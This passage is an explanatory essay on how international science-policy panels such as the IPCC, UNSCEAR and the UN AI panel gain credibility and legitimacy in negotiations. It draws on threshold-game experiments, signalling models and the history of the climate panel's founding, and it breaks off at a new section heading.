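# Science-policy panels in international negotiation: universal legitimacy and technical depth

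## What a science-policy panel is and what "universal" can mean

A science-policy panel is a standing body that reviews existing research and reports on it to governments. In its reports, called assessments, the panel judges what the published evidence shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree. Climate change, biodiversity and atomic radiation each have a panel, and the United Nations (UN) set one up for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025. Governments use assessments when they negotiate over hazards that cross borders. Agreement on the facts does not guarantee a deal, but Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, regard it as a precondition for the progress that states have made on climate, biodiversity and radiation.

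Some assessments come from a few experts in a few countries, and others from a process that involves nearly every state. In November 2023 the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned what is now called the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and an interim version was ready six months later. It covered a narrow subject closely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) covers a broader subject and typically needs five to seven years for its reports, and representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. Yet a diplomat may get further with the IPCC's kind of report, because the other delegation's government has already agreed to the wording.

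Panels assess existing research rather than run their own experiments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind the UN AI panel, is typical. It asks members to synthesise and analyse existing research and to produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A minister can learn from such a report what a ban or a tax would probably achieve, but not which to choose. Leaving out recommendations protects the scientists, since opponents of a recommended policy have a reason to attack the evidence too. Staying non-prescriptive is hard in practice. Eckley's *Designing effective assessments* (2001) describes a workshop of researchers and practitioners in Copenhagen where some participants wanted no mixing of science with policy, while others thought that any report that frames an issue sends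 policy signals, intentionally or not.

A finished assessment can enter a negotiation by several routes, none of which obliges governments to act on it. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reports directly to the General Assembly, which passes resolutions acknowledging its reports. In the climate panel, the same governments approve the summary and later bargain over emissions. The UN AI panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. Under the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, there are few formal reports, and modellers instead give negotiators feedback on policy options, including the cost of control measures.

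### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The usual vocabulary for explaining why governments use one assessment and shelve another comes from a 2002 working paper by a group of researchers around Harvard University, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues). The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argued that science is more likely to lead to action when institutions raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of their information together.

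Credibility is the degree to which users believe an assessment is scientifically sound. Relevance, which researchers call salience, is the degree to which it answers the questions its users face. Relevance includes timing, since a good answer that arrives after the decision is of little use. Legitimacy is the degree to which users think the people who produced the assessment worked fairly and considered users' interests and views.

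Cash and colleagues explain why each quality is needed by starting with a simple case, in which one scientist advises one official. The main difficulty there is that the scientist may be interested in different questions from the ones the official has to settle. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must also decide whom to believe. Once a second official with other interests is involved, the two officials can quarrel over who chose the experts and whose concerns set the agenda. A global negotiation has nearly two hundred delegations instead of two officials, which is why legitimacy matters so much more there than in a national ministry.

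Any one of these qualities can fail while the others hold. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked relevance. It addressed questions that held little interest for its intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years. Its designers had given priority to peer review and the vetting of participants, and people from developing countries began to ask why the work had so little room for their scientists and perspectives. The IPCC later had trouble with credibility. The governments that use its summaries approve them, but Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

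Such an accusation does damage even if it is wrong, because all three qualities are judgements that users make, and users differ. Cash and colleagues give the example of a state geological survey's groundwater study. State officials trust it because the survey has the best geologists in the state and the study was peer reviewed, but local landowners distrust it because they think the geologists do not understand conditions on their land. Few users on either side can check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part, which organisation stood behind it and whether somebody's interests seemed to steer it. Participation therefore affects credibility as well as legitimacy.

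An assessment that falls below some minimum on any of the three qualities is likely to have no effect, however well it does on the other two. Part of the evidence for this comes from the Great Plains of the United States, where farmers in several states are pumping down the same aquifer. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers supplied the questions for a computer model of the groundwater, such as what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal geologists did the modelling and provided the peer review, and technicians from the local water district collected the well readings. Several districts in Texas, by contrast, had no close ties to universities or state agencies. By the late 1990s their managers had local authority and were ready to regulate pumping, but they lacked usable findings that would persuade their own constituents.

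Raising one quality of an assessment often lowers another. Officials who help frame the questions make the assessment more relevant but also make it look political. If scientists shut officials out, they protect their credibility but risk answering questions that nobody in government has. Sometimes one change improves several qualities. When developing-country scientists join a panel dominated by northern researchers, they may add missing knowledge, put more useful questions on the agenda and give more countries a stake in the result.

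The scheme is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. The Harvard project arrived at its three terms largely by sorting the reasons why assessments had failed to influence policy, according to Eckley, and it never settled on a definition of an effective assessment. Cash and colleagues do not claim to know where the minimum levels lie, and they admit they found no formula for the balance. Used after the fact, though, the terms separate three complaints that tend to be mixed together in a negotiation: that the science is wrong, that it is irrelevant, and that those complaining were not consulted.

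### Three places where states can take part

When people call a panel universal, they mean that all or nearly all states can take part in it, but they seldom specify how. States can appoint the experts, sit on the panel or approve its text, and a panel can open one of these roles to every state without opening the others.

Voting on a panel's experts gives a government some say over the mix of countries and disciplines, but none over the findings. The UN AI panel works this way. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. The Assembly, where every member state has a vote, then appointed them.

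Membership differs between intergovernmental and expert panels. The members of an intergovernmental panel are states, which govern its procedures and approve at least part of its reports, while scientists do the writing. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, are both intergovernmental. An expert panel is made up of individuals who write in their own name and don't need governments to approve the text. The UN AI panel is an expert panel with 40 members, no more than two of whom may share a nationality. Even if all 40 came from different countries, about 150 of the UN's 193 member states would have no citizen on it.

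Approval ties governments most closely to the findings. They normally approve only the summary for policymakers, the short version of an assessment, and leave the long scientific report to its authors. A government that has accepted a sentence in the summary will find it awkward to dispute later. But approval takes time and lets every government press for softer wording. It can also be much looser. Scientists mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom carried out the ozone assessments known as the "blue books", and parties to the global negotiations accepted them because the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme had reviewed and issued them.

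Four bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Who appoints | Who sits or writes | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Governments appoint the leadership | 195 member states; scientists write | All member states, for the summary |
| Radiation committee (UNSCEAR) | UN General Assembly | Scientists from 31 countries | No government, though governments review drafts |
| UN AI panel | UN General Assembly | 40 individuals | No government |
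| AI Safety Report, first edition | Britain set the procedures | International writing team, with advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN | The chair |

UNSCEAR and the UN AI panel are universal only through the General Assembly, which appoints their members. The climate panel is universal both in its membership and in how its members approve the summary, and its reports take years as a result.

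A country can also hold a seat without contributing much. In several cases discussed at the Copenhagen workshop, taking part "on paper", as a listed author or by attending a meeting, was apparently enough for a country to accept the process as legitimate, but not enough to make the results useful. Eckley cites research on India, where decision-makers got little use out of the IPCC's reports, and concludes that relevance takes much more substantive involvement than legitimacy does. A long list of participating countries is therefore decent evidence that governments will accept a report as fair, but only weak evidence that they will find it useful.

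### Depth and independence

People who favour small expert bodies usually praise their technical depth and independence together. Technical depth is how far an assessment goes into specialised, current or confidential evidence. Independence is the authors' freedom from influence by anyone with a stake in the findings. Experts may have both when governments leave them alone, but nothing ensures it.

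Pouget and colleagues rated competence and independence separately when they compared possible hosts for a yearly report on advanced AI. They rated the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries with a long record of technical reports, strong on competence but mixed on independence, because its decisions need the consensus of its member governments. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies, strong on independence but uncertain on competence. They offer these rough ratings only as a starting point for closer analysis.

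The first AI Safety Report had technical depth but relied on one government. The UK AI Safety Institute, a state body with specialist knowledge of advanced systems, hosted the work, and Pouget and colleagues consider its expertise a significant advantage. Britain alone set the procedures, though it used that power to give the chair full editorial control. An independent panel, by contrast, can lack depth. In the same paper, written a year before the UN AI panel existed, Pouget and colleagues doubted that a UN body could match a dedicated outside group on advanced AI, because it would have to spread its resources over many subjects and would have a less knowledgeable secretariat.

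It also matters whom a panel is independent of. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the states that designed the UN AI panel widely agreed it needed protection from the technology industry. They also wanted to limit the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and money, to administrative support. In Oweke's account, they argued over how far to keep governments out. Despite the concern about industry, four of the panel's forty experts have their main job at large American technology companies. People in such jobs are likely to know things about current systems that outsiders do not, so a panel without them would be more independent but quite possibly less technically deep.

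Some audiences don't require scientists to be independent. In the air pollution talks, the negotiators, who had dealt with the subject regularly for more than 20 years, found scientists credible even though they represented governments and often worked for regulators. Eckley judged that the same arrangement would have failed on climate change, where the dispute was sharper and scientists needed more credibility.

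Confidential evidence is also a problem because it adds depth that other people cannot check. Much of the newest data on advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. The first AI Safety Report used only published sources, some of them not peer-reviewed. Readers in any country could look up the sources behind a finding, but the writers could not use company or classified data that might have changed it.

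## Why a government believes one body and discounts another

An agreed fact can change what a country stands to gain by cooperating, even if its interests stay the same. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) demonstrated this with a game that 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played for real money in groups of ten.

Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, some cheap and some expensive, and the €15 for the damage from a climate catastrophe, though the experimenters did not mention the climate to the players. Each player also had €20 that could not go into the pool, so that nobody would lose money overall.

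Without the threshold, the game is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by paying nothing although the group would do better if everyone paid. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer, but it returns €0.50 to the group. If everybody knows that the threshold is 150 chips and all ten players buy 15, each spends €6 and goes home with €32.50. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 saves the €6, but the group misses the threshold and the player goes home with €22.75, so cheating leaves the player worse off. The group can still fail if the players doubt one another, since buying chips is pointless if nobody else does.

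Before paying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. Barrett and Dannenberg varied what the players knew. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Some knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Others knew the loss but only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after they had paid. In the remaining groups, both were uncertain.

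Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it. In each of the other two, one player had contributed far less than promised. Groups did no worse when they did not know the size of the loss. All 20 groups that did not know the threshold suffered the loss. Sixteen of them had put in too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the best of the others still faced an 80% risk. Groups that did not know the threshold contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, compared with more than 150 for groups that did, although they had proposed higher targets. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, while most of those who did not know it contributed less than they had pledged.

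Real thresholds are never known exactly, so it matters how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated this for their game. Suppose the group is aiming for the top of the range of possible thresholds, where it would be safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, which is its price less the €0.05 it would have returned. If the range is 20 chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by one in twenty, an expected cost of €0.75, so holding back pays. If the range is ten chips wide, the expected cost is €1.50 and holding back does not pay. The break-even width is 15 divided by 0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested five ranges around the same average, with 100 students in each.

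| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who paid at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 to 20 saved none of these groups, though it would be a major advance in most sciences. Narrowing it further, from 20 to 10, made a large difference. The figure of 15.8 applies only to the laboratory, where ten players with identical costs had one round to play. But the change may well be similarly abrupt outside it, and if so, a panel can do years of good work on a threshold without changing what any government does.

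### What agreed facts leave unsettled

Even in the groups that failed, all ten players knew and accepted the same range, but each gained by leaving the expensive chips to the others. Governments can likewise all accept an assessment that states its uncertainty honestly, and each still gain by leaving the expensive action to others. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries then need some means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

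Knowing where a threshold lies is not enough to keep countries below it if staying below costs too much. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012), which sets out the theory behind the experiments, found that a treaty can easily coordinate countries when the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe are high relative to the costs. When the net benefits are lower, treaties typically sustain only modest emissions cuts.

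The game also leaves out disputes over who pays, because all its players were alike. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, studied how states argued over the summaries of the IPCC's Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports and found that they tried to shift the text towards their bargaining positions. The main split was between large polluters that industrialised long ago, such as Britain and the United States, and those that industrialised more recently, such as China and India. These countries were less likely to agree with one another on relatively certain findings. Hai argues that firm science leaves states little room to cast doubt on the problem, so they argue instead about who caused it and who should bear the cost. Better evidence can therefore increase conflict in a negotiation, although a dispute over responsibility and cost is arguably progress from a dispute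 over whether the problem exists.

### Advice from an interested party

Players in the laboratory had no reason to doubt the threshold, because the experimenters announced it. But a delegation that hears of a threshold from another country's scientists has to wonder what that country wants. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted a threshold based on science because they would not have believed one set by politicians.

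Economists usually analyse this problem with a model from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper proves that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender will reveal only the rough category the truth falls into. In the most informative outcome, the receiver does better the more similar the two parties' preferences are.

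A simple example shows why the categories have to be rough. Suppose a hazard's severity is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The government wants a response equal to the severity, and its adviser always wants one that is 0.1 stronger. If the government took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to each of them. The government would learn to subtract it, the adviser would add more, and the figures would lose their meaning. But the adviser can credibly report whether the severity is below or above 0.3. The government answers "below" with a response of 0.15 and "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two categories. An adviser who has measured 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If the responses they wanted differed by only 0.02, the adviser could credibly use five categories. If they differed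 by 0.25 or more, the government would learn nothing from any message.

The adviser in this model measures the hazard perfectly, but the government still learns little because the two want different things. Similarly, a small expert panel in a negotiation can have the best evidence available, but its audience may still discount its warnings because they expect the panel to give them regardless. The model also implies that no source is equally believable to everyone. For example, allied states may learn a great deal from a report their group produces, while their rivals learn almost nothing from it.

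### Why the assent of opponents counts for more

In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), Thompson uses similar reasoning to explain why powerful states ask the UN Security Council to approve military action that they could take without it. Thompson borrows from research on US congressional committees. Legislators cannot study every bill, so they rely on committees, and they learn most from a committee whose members disagree with each other but are together typical of the chamber. If a committee of enthusiasts backs a bill, other legislators learn little, because the enthusiasts would have backed it anyway.

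A "coalition of the willing" consists of states that already favour an action. The Security Council, by contrast, has fifteen members from different regions, and it can act only if nine vote in favour and no permanent member uses its veto. When it approves an action, outsiders can infer that states with different interests found the case acceptable. Thompson cites a poll from January 2003, shortly before the Iraq war, in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN, the more mixed source, over the American administration if the two disagreed on the facts about Iraq's weapons.

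A powerful state that goes through such a body loses time and freedom of action and exposes itself to scrutiny. Thompson argues that these burdens are useful because a state with threatening aims would be less willing to accept them. Similarly, a government that submits its evidence to a panel it cannot control probably shows that it expects the evidence to hold up.

Thompson argues that leaders already understand the likely consequences of a war and mainly want to know the intentions of the state starting it, while members of the public know much less and use an endorsement as a shortcut. When the subject is a technical hazard, most governments are more like the public, because few have the staff to check a climate model or the safety tests of an advanced AI system. Thompson's argument about endorsements should therefore be stronger for scientific assessments than for wars, though the evidence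 for it comes mainly from a case study of the 1990–91 Gulf War.

In this argument, a government accepts a finding because a rival had every reason to object and signed anyway. The usual argument about legitimacy is that a government accepts a finding because it considers the process fair. But even a fair panel could give outsiders little information if all its members wanted the same answer from the start.

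### An invented example

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A government gives a newly reported hazard a 0.30 chance of being serious. A group of like-minded states, all in favour of strict rules, would report the hazard as serious with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.60 if it is not. Of 1,000 such hazards, 300 would be serious. The group would issue warnings for 285 of these and for 420 of the 700 harmless ones. Only 285 of its 705 warnings would be right, so a warning raises the government's estimate from 0.30 to about 0.40.

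A mixed body, which includes states that would lose from strict rules, would report "serious" with probability 0.70 when a hazard is serious and 0.05 when it is harmless. Over the same 1,000 hazards it gives 210 correct warnings and 35 false ones, so its warning raises the government's estimate that a hazard is serious to 0.86. The weight of a warning depends on how much likelier it is when the hazard is serious than when it is harmless. That ratio is about 1.6 for the like-minded group and 14 for the mixed body. If the government acts only when it thinks a hazard is more likely serious than not, a warning from the like-minded group can never lead it to act, even though that group spots nearly every serious hazard.

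Because the mixed body is cautious, it fails to warn about 90 of the 300 serious hazards (30%), while the like-minded group misses 15. If the mixed body is silent, a government lowers its estimate to 0.12, which is reassuring but far from safe. Silence from the like-minded group would lower the estimate to 0.05, because that group warns readily and misses few serious hazards. A government therefore learns most from either body when it acts against its usual tendency to warn or stay silent.

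The mixed body's figures could arise if it consists of the like-minded group and a group of sceptics, who judge separately, and it warns only when both consider the hazard serious. If the sceptics would report "serious" with probability 0.74 for a serious hazard and 0.08 for a harmless one, the joint probabilities are about 0.70 and 0.05. A warning from the sceptics alone would have raised the government's estimate to 0.80, and the like-minded group's agreement adds only another six percentage points.

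### When a mixed membership adds little

The calculation works only if the sceptics judge for themselves. If both groups rely on the same studies, they will make the same mistakes. Suppose a flawed data set makes 20% of harmless hazards look serious to everybody. The mixed body's false alarms then rise from 5% to about 20%, and its warning lifts the estimate to 0.60 instead of 0.86. Adding countries does not help if they all rely on the same data.

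Vote trading also makes a signature weaker evidence that a state believes the science. A state may accept a sentence it doubts in return for a change elsewhere in the text or a concession unrelated to science. Deference is harder for outsiders to detect. A small delegation with no specialists may sign because a larger neighbour has signed, so a text with 190 signatures may rest on the judgement of a dozen governments.

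States that are rivals in general can still be allies on a particular issue. Hai found that large polluters were more likely to agree with each other on relatively uncertain science, which lets them weaken the case for strong climate agreements together. Hai calls this evidence only suggestive. If the finding is right, a mixed body's warnings keep much of their value, because those states had to accept them. But when the science is unsettled, as it usually is for new hazards, the lack of a warning is poor evidence of safety.

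### How negotiators take in a forecast

All of this assumes that governments revise their beliefs when they receive good information. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) tests that assumption through interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

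The interviewers asked each person to estimate the probability of various amounts of global warming by 2100, from less than 2°C to more than 4°C. They then showed the range of warming that major climate models predicted for an emissions path based on countries' pledges, and asked for the probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path. About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their answers. On average, the second answers stayed closer to people's first answers than to the forecast.

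Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with 140 European business students who had trained for a mock climate negotiation. The students started from beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved closer to the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly. The policymakers were more confident in their first guesses, which may explain part of the gap, but confidence cannot explain why negotiators stayed further from the forecast than the other policymakers in Paris, who were just as confident. Bosetti and colleagues suspect that negotiators were wary of departing from their country's official position. In a preprint, they add that some respondents may have ignored the assumption about emissions and used their own expectations instead. Experts on the negotiations would be especially prone to that, which would make them seem less willing to change their beliefs than they were.

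Everyone in the study saw forecasts from the same kind of source, so the study cannot show whether a different panel would have persuaded more people. But policymakers did move closer to the forecast when the chart showed every model's estimate as a separate dot, rather than only the average and the range, although this did not hold for warming above 4°C. This may be because readers could see that many separate models gave similar estimates, which is a good reason to believe a forecast. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) describes research with more than 4,000 people in Britain, in which the IPCC's wording of risks could have the opposite effect, making scientists seem divided and their predictions extreme.

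Better evidence on the source comes from education policy. Crawfurd, Hares and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding education policy preferences*, surveyed 931 senior officials in 35 low- and middle-income countries. Each official guessed the effect of a teaching programme, learned what a study had found, and then estimated the effect in their own country. About 64% did not change their estimate, though about a third of the sample had already guessed correctly. Only 15% moved towards the study's result.

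Officials were about five percentage points more likely to move towards a study's result if it came from a developing country, a large difference given how few moved at all. Learning that the study was a randomised trial, the method many researchers trust most, made no difference. The preference for developing-country evidence may be reasonable, since a result from Kenya may well be a better guide to Malawi than one from the United States. Still, a panel that improves its methods but ignores where its evidence comes from may be improving something that matters little to these officials.

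### Whether government approval helps or hurts

Public opinion matters because it limits what leaders can sign, and people seem to dislike politicians being close to scientists. In *'Follow the science'*, Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 3,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary scientists or politicians as sources of information on COVID-19. The descriptions differed in eight ways, including whether a scientist adjusted decisions to suit politicians' beliefs. Competence was central to people's trust in scientists, but the standing of their advice to policymakers also mattered.

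Other experiments varied the source of a message. In *Enlisting the support of trusted sources to tackle policy problems* (2019), a proposal on drug-resistant infections won more public support when it came from scientists than from the government. *The credibility of scientific communication sources regarding climate change* reports that people in Spain believed information on carbon dioxide emissions to different degrees depending on whether it was released by a government, a business association, an environmental group, an international body or a research institute.

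Party politics more clearly damages trust in science. *The impact of politicized and costly climate policies on trust* found that people trusted scientific information about the climate less when a party was associated with the policy, whichever party it was. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reported a later experiment in which Donald Trump's supporters trusted the journal less after learning of the endorsement. They also trusted American scientists in general slightly less, while Biden's supporters did not trust scientists significantly more.

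None of these experiments compared the same assessment with and without government approval. They mostly concern one government or one party, and a reader who sees a single politician beside a scientist can guess which way the advice leans. Approval by nearly two hundred governments that disagree with one another is much less likely to look like favouritism towards any of them. By Thompson's reasoning, such approval should raise trust, at least among diplomats, who know how hard it is to get. The public may notice only that politicians were involved in writing the text.

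## Climate and biodiversity: expert assessments followed by intergovernmental bodies

Two historical cases are a rough substitute for the missing experiment. Governments received assessments from independent experts on climate change in the 1980s and on biodiversity about twenty years later. In both cases, they then created their own body to assess the same subject.

### Villach and the six advisers

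In 1985 the UN Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, brought an international group of scientists to Villach in Austria. The group concluded that global temperature would rise more in the first half of the next century than ever before in human history. Recent research had shown how much methane and other trace gases added to the effect of carbon dioxide. With these gases included, the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide would come by about 2030, earlier than from carbon dioxide alone. The scientists urged policymakers to start exploring policies with them and raised the possibility of a global treaty.

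The International Science Council, the federation's successor, credits the study behind the conference with shaping the climate recommendations of *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a UN commission on environment and development. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had just steered governments to a convention on the ozone layer and wanted to negotiate a climate treaty at once.

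The science might have supported a climate treaty in 1985. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, argues that the evidence on climate that year was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the ozone convention, and much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when they signed the air pollution convention in 1979. But influential governments had already backed those two treaties, and none had backed a climate treaty, which might eventually force countries to rebuild their energy systems. The Villach scientists came mostly from developed countries and spoke only for themselves, so their conclusions did not commit any government.

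In July 1986 the three organisations set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases to follow up the conference. It had six members, two from each organisation. Nobody doubted their credentials, but one of them, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to its sponsors' governing bodies or to national governments. One observer compared the members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. The officials who would have had to design and carry out a climate policy knew little about the group's work and had no say in its priorities.

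Another member, Gordon Goodman, eventually obtained a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, one in Villach and one in Bellagio, Italy. The participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to 20 to 50 millimetres per decade.

In the Magdeburg experiments, groups that knew the threshold for disaster nearly always avoided it, so a limit that every government accepted could have been valuable. Agrawala gives two reasons why this one could not serve that purpose. The advisory group's busy members had little control over the workshop participants who produced it. It also went beyond the science. Some ecosystems may have a threshold, but researchers had little basis for a single figure covering all natural and economic systems, and calling a rate of warming tolerable is a value judgement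 that scientists have no special authority to make. The workshop findings came out in four volumes in 1990, when the first report of the new intergovernmental panel overshadowed them. The advisory group held its last meeting that year.

### Why the United States wanted a panel of governments

After Villach, Tolba wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Hecht and Tirpak, both officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, describe the response in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), a history they call decidedly American in perspective. A board of federal agencies met to draft a reply but could not agree on one. Most agencies opposed negotiating a treaty because senior officials considered the evidence contradictory and expected any policy to be expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a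 treaty but suggested that governments first prepare an assessment together.

The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects the department had motives besides concern about legitimacy. It had been running its own climate assessment, which competed with the international one for the same scientists, and its officials had tried to promote the department's assessment at Villach with little success.

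The agencies settled on what they called an intergovernmental mechanism for assessing the science, which they supported for different reasons. Some saw a way to "buy time", as Hecht and Tirpak put it, before any serious decision. Others expected a joint assessment to build agreement, as they thought the ozone assessments had done. American officials also wanted to keep Tolba from running climate policy the way he had run ozone policy, so they proposed that his agency share the new body with the World Meteorological Organization. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the panel's history, adds that the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of government action. The United States later chaired the panel's working group on policy responses, and reportedly used that position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that no further action was urgent.

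The World Meteorological Organization, whose largest funder was the United States, took up the American idea of an intergovernmental body in May and June 1987. Governments thus asked for the body months before that year's workshops and a year before the Toronto conference of June 1988, which called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. People often tell the story in a different order. Michael Oppenheimer, an American scientist who attended the workshops, wrote that their report led to the Toronto conference, which then gave impetus to the IPCC. The governments' request also came before the hot summer of 1988, when drought hit the United States and the scientist James Hansen told the Senate that he was 99% certain the decade's warmth was no accident. Public alarm therefore cannot explain the decision to create the panel, though it may have helped the panel once it existed.

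Other governments agreed because they wanted to watch the assessment closely. A serious climate policy would affect energy and land use, so they had more to lose than they had over ozone. By the panel's first session in November 1988, governments had already settled who would lead its three working groups: Britain for science, the Soviet Union for impacts and the United States for responses.

### Bringing in developing countries

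Bolin became the panel's first chair. When the American climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. He asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?"

In March 1988, the head of the World Meteorological Organization invited governments to join the panel, asking for a fair geographical spread but also for a panel small enough to work effectively. At the first session, the members agreed to give each working group a small core membership, but they dropped this plan in 1989 so that more developing countries could take part.

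Only 14 countries from outside the OECD attended the panel's first session. The number rose to 48 by 1990, when the panel approved its first report, and to 98 by 1995. Travel funding helped increase attendance. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by 80 experts from developing countries, and over the years such trips took up almost half of its annual trust fund budget. A special committee under the French diplomat Jean Ripert found that money was only one of the obstacles. Many developing countries also had few trained scientists and little information about climate change, and their ministries did not coordinate with one another.

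It was easier to arrange for experts from developing countries to attend meetings than to make them authors. New rules in 1993 required every chapter of the second assessment to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and gave each working group one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Agrawala nevertheless calls the result a partial success. The second assessment still drew many of its global conclusions from data on a few rich countries. In many countries, the weather service received the panel's letters and often failed to pass them on to the ministries of energy or transport. Cuba used the panel to help train more than 50 scientists, but it already had a good supply of educated researchers.

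The slow start had political consequences. Tolba had hoped to draft the treaty in a small task force with experts from the panel. Many African governments supported the panel, but Brazil and Mexico distrusted it because developing countries had so far played a limited part in it. The two countries also regarded climate change as a development question as much as a technical one. With other large developing countries, they pressed for the UN General Assembly to take over the negotiations, which it did in December 1990. The panel continued to assess the science but lost its direct role in writing the treaty.

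### From the 1990 report to the 1992 convention

In its first scientific summary, the panel predicted that, if emissions continued as usual, the world would warm faster over the next century than it had at any time in the past 10,000 years. The Villach scientists had told governments much the same in 1985, but their warning led to an advisory group without a budget. By most accounts, the panel's warning did much to bring about the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which 154 countries signed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

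This is about the closest the climate case comes to showing what happens when a different body delivers the same finding, though other things changed too. Climate models had improved, the public was much more worried, and the end of the Cold War had made European ministers eager to lead on the environment. Still, participants thought the panel itself made a difference. Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations in their first years, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. Ripert thought that because the panel was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. Ripert was a diplomat with no scientific reputation to protect, but both he and Agrawala had ties to the panel. Ripert had chaired one of its committees, and Agrawala had worked for it as an analyst.

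The panel's three working groups also differed greatly in influence, although they answered to the same governments. The science group belonged to a mature field with recognisable experts, and it sent its chapters to many outside reviewers. Lawyers and negotiators dominated the group on policy responses, and the panel did not require that group's chapters to be reviewed. Hecht and Tirpak call the science report first-rate and the other two uneven. Only the science summary carried much authority in the negotiations. Government participation evidently could not make up for weak evidence or a lack of agreement among experts.

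Approval also did not persuade everyone within a government. The United States approved the 1990 summary along with the other governments, yet three of President George H. W. Bush's most senior advisers remained unconvinced that the science justified the cost of action. White House officials were reading a report in which the Marshall Institute, a Washington group, argued that existing climate models were too inaccurate to justify any policy. The president's economists estimated that switching to cleaner energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100, while a congressional research office thought the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% in 25 years at little cost.

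The European Community wanted binding targets with dates. The United States refused until the end, and British negotiators drafted a deliberately convoluted passage that let both sides sign. The convention therefore rested on shared findings about the climate but left out binding targets, which would have been the most expensive commitment to keep.

### The dispute over national emissions

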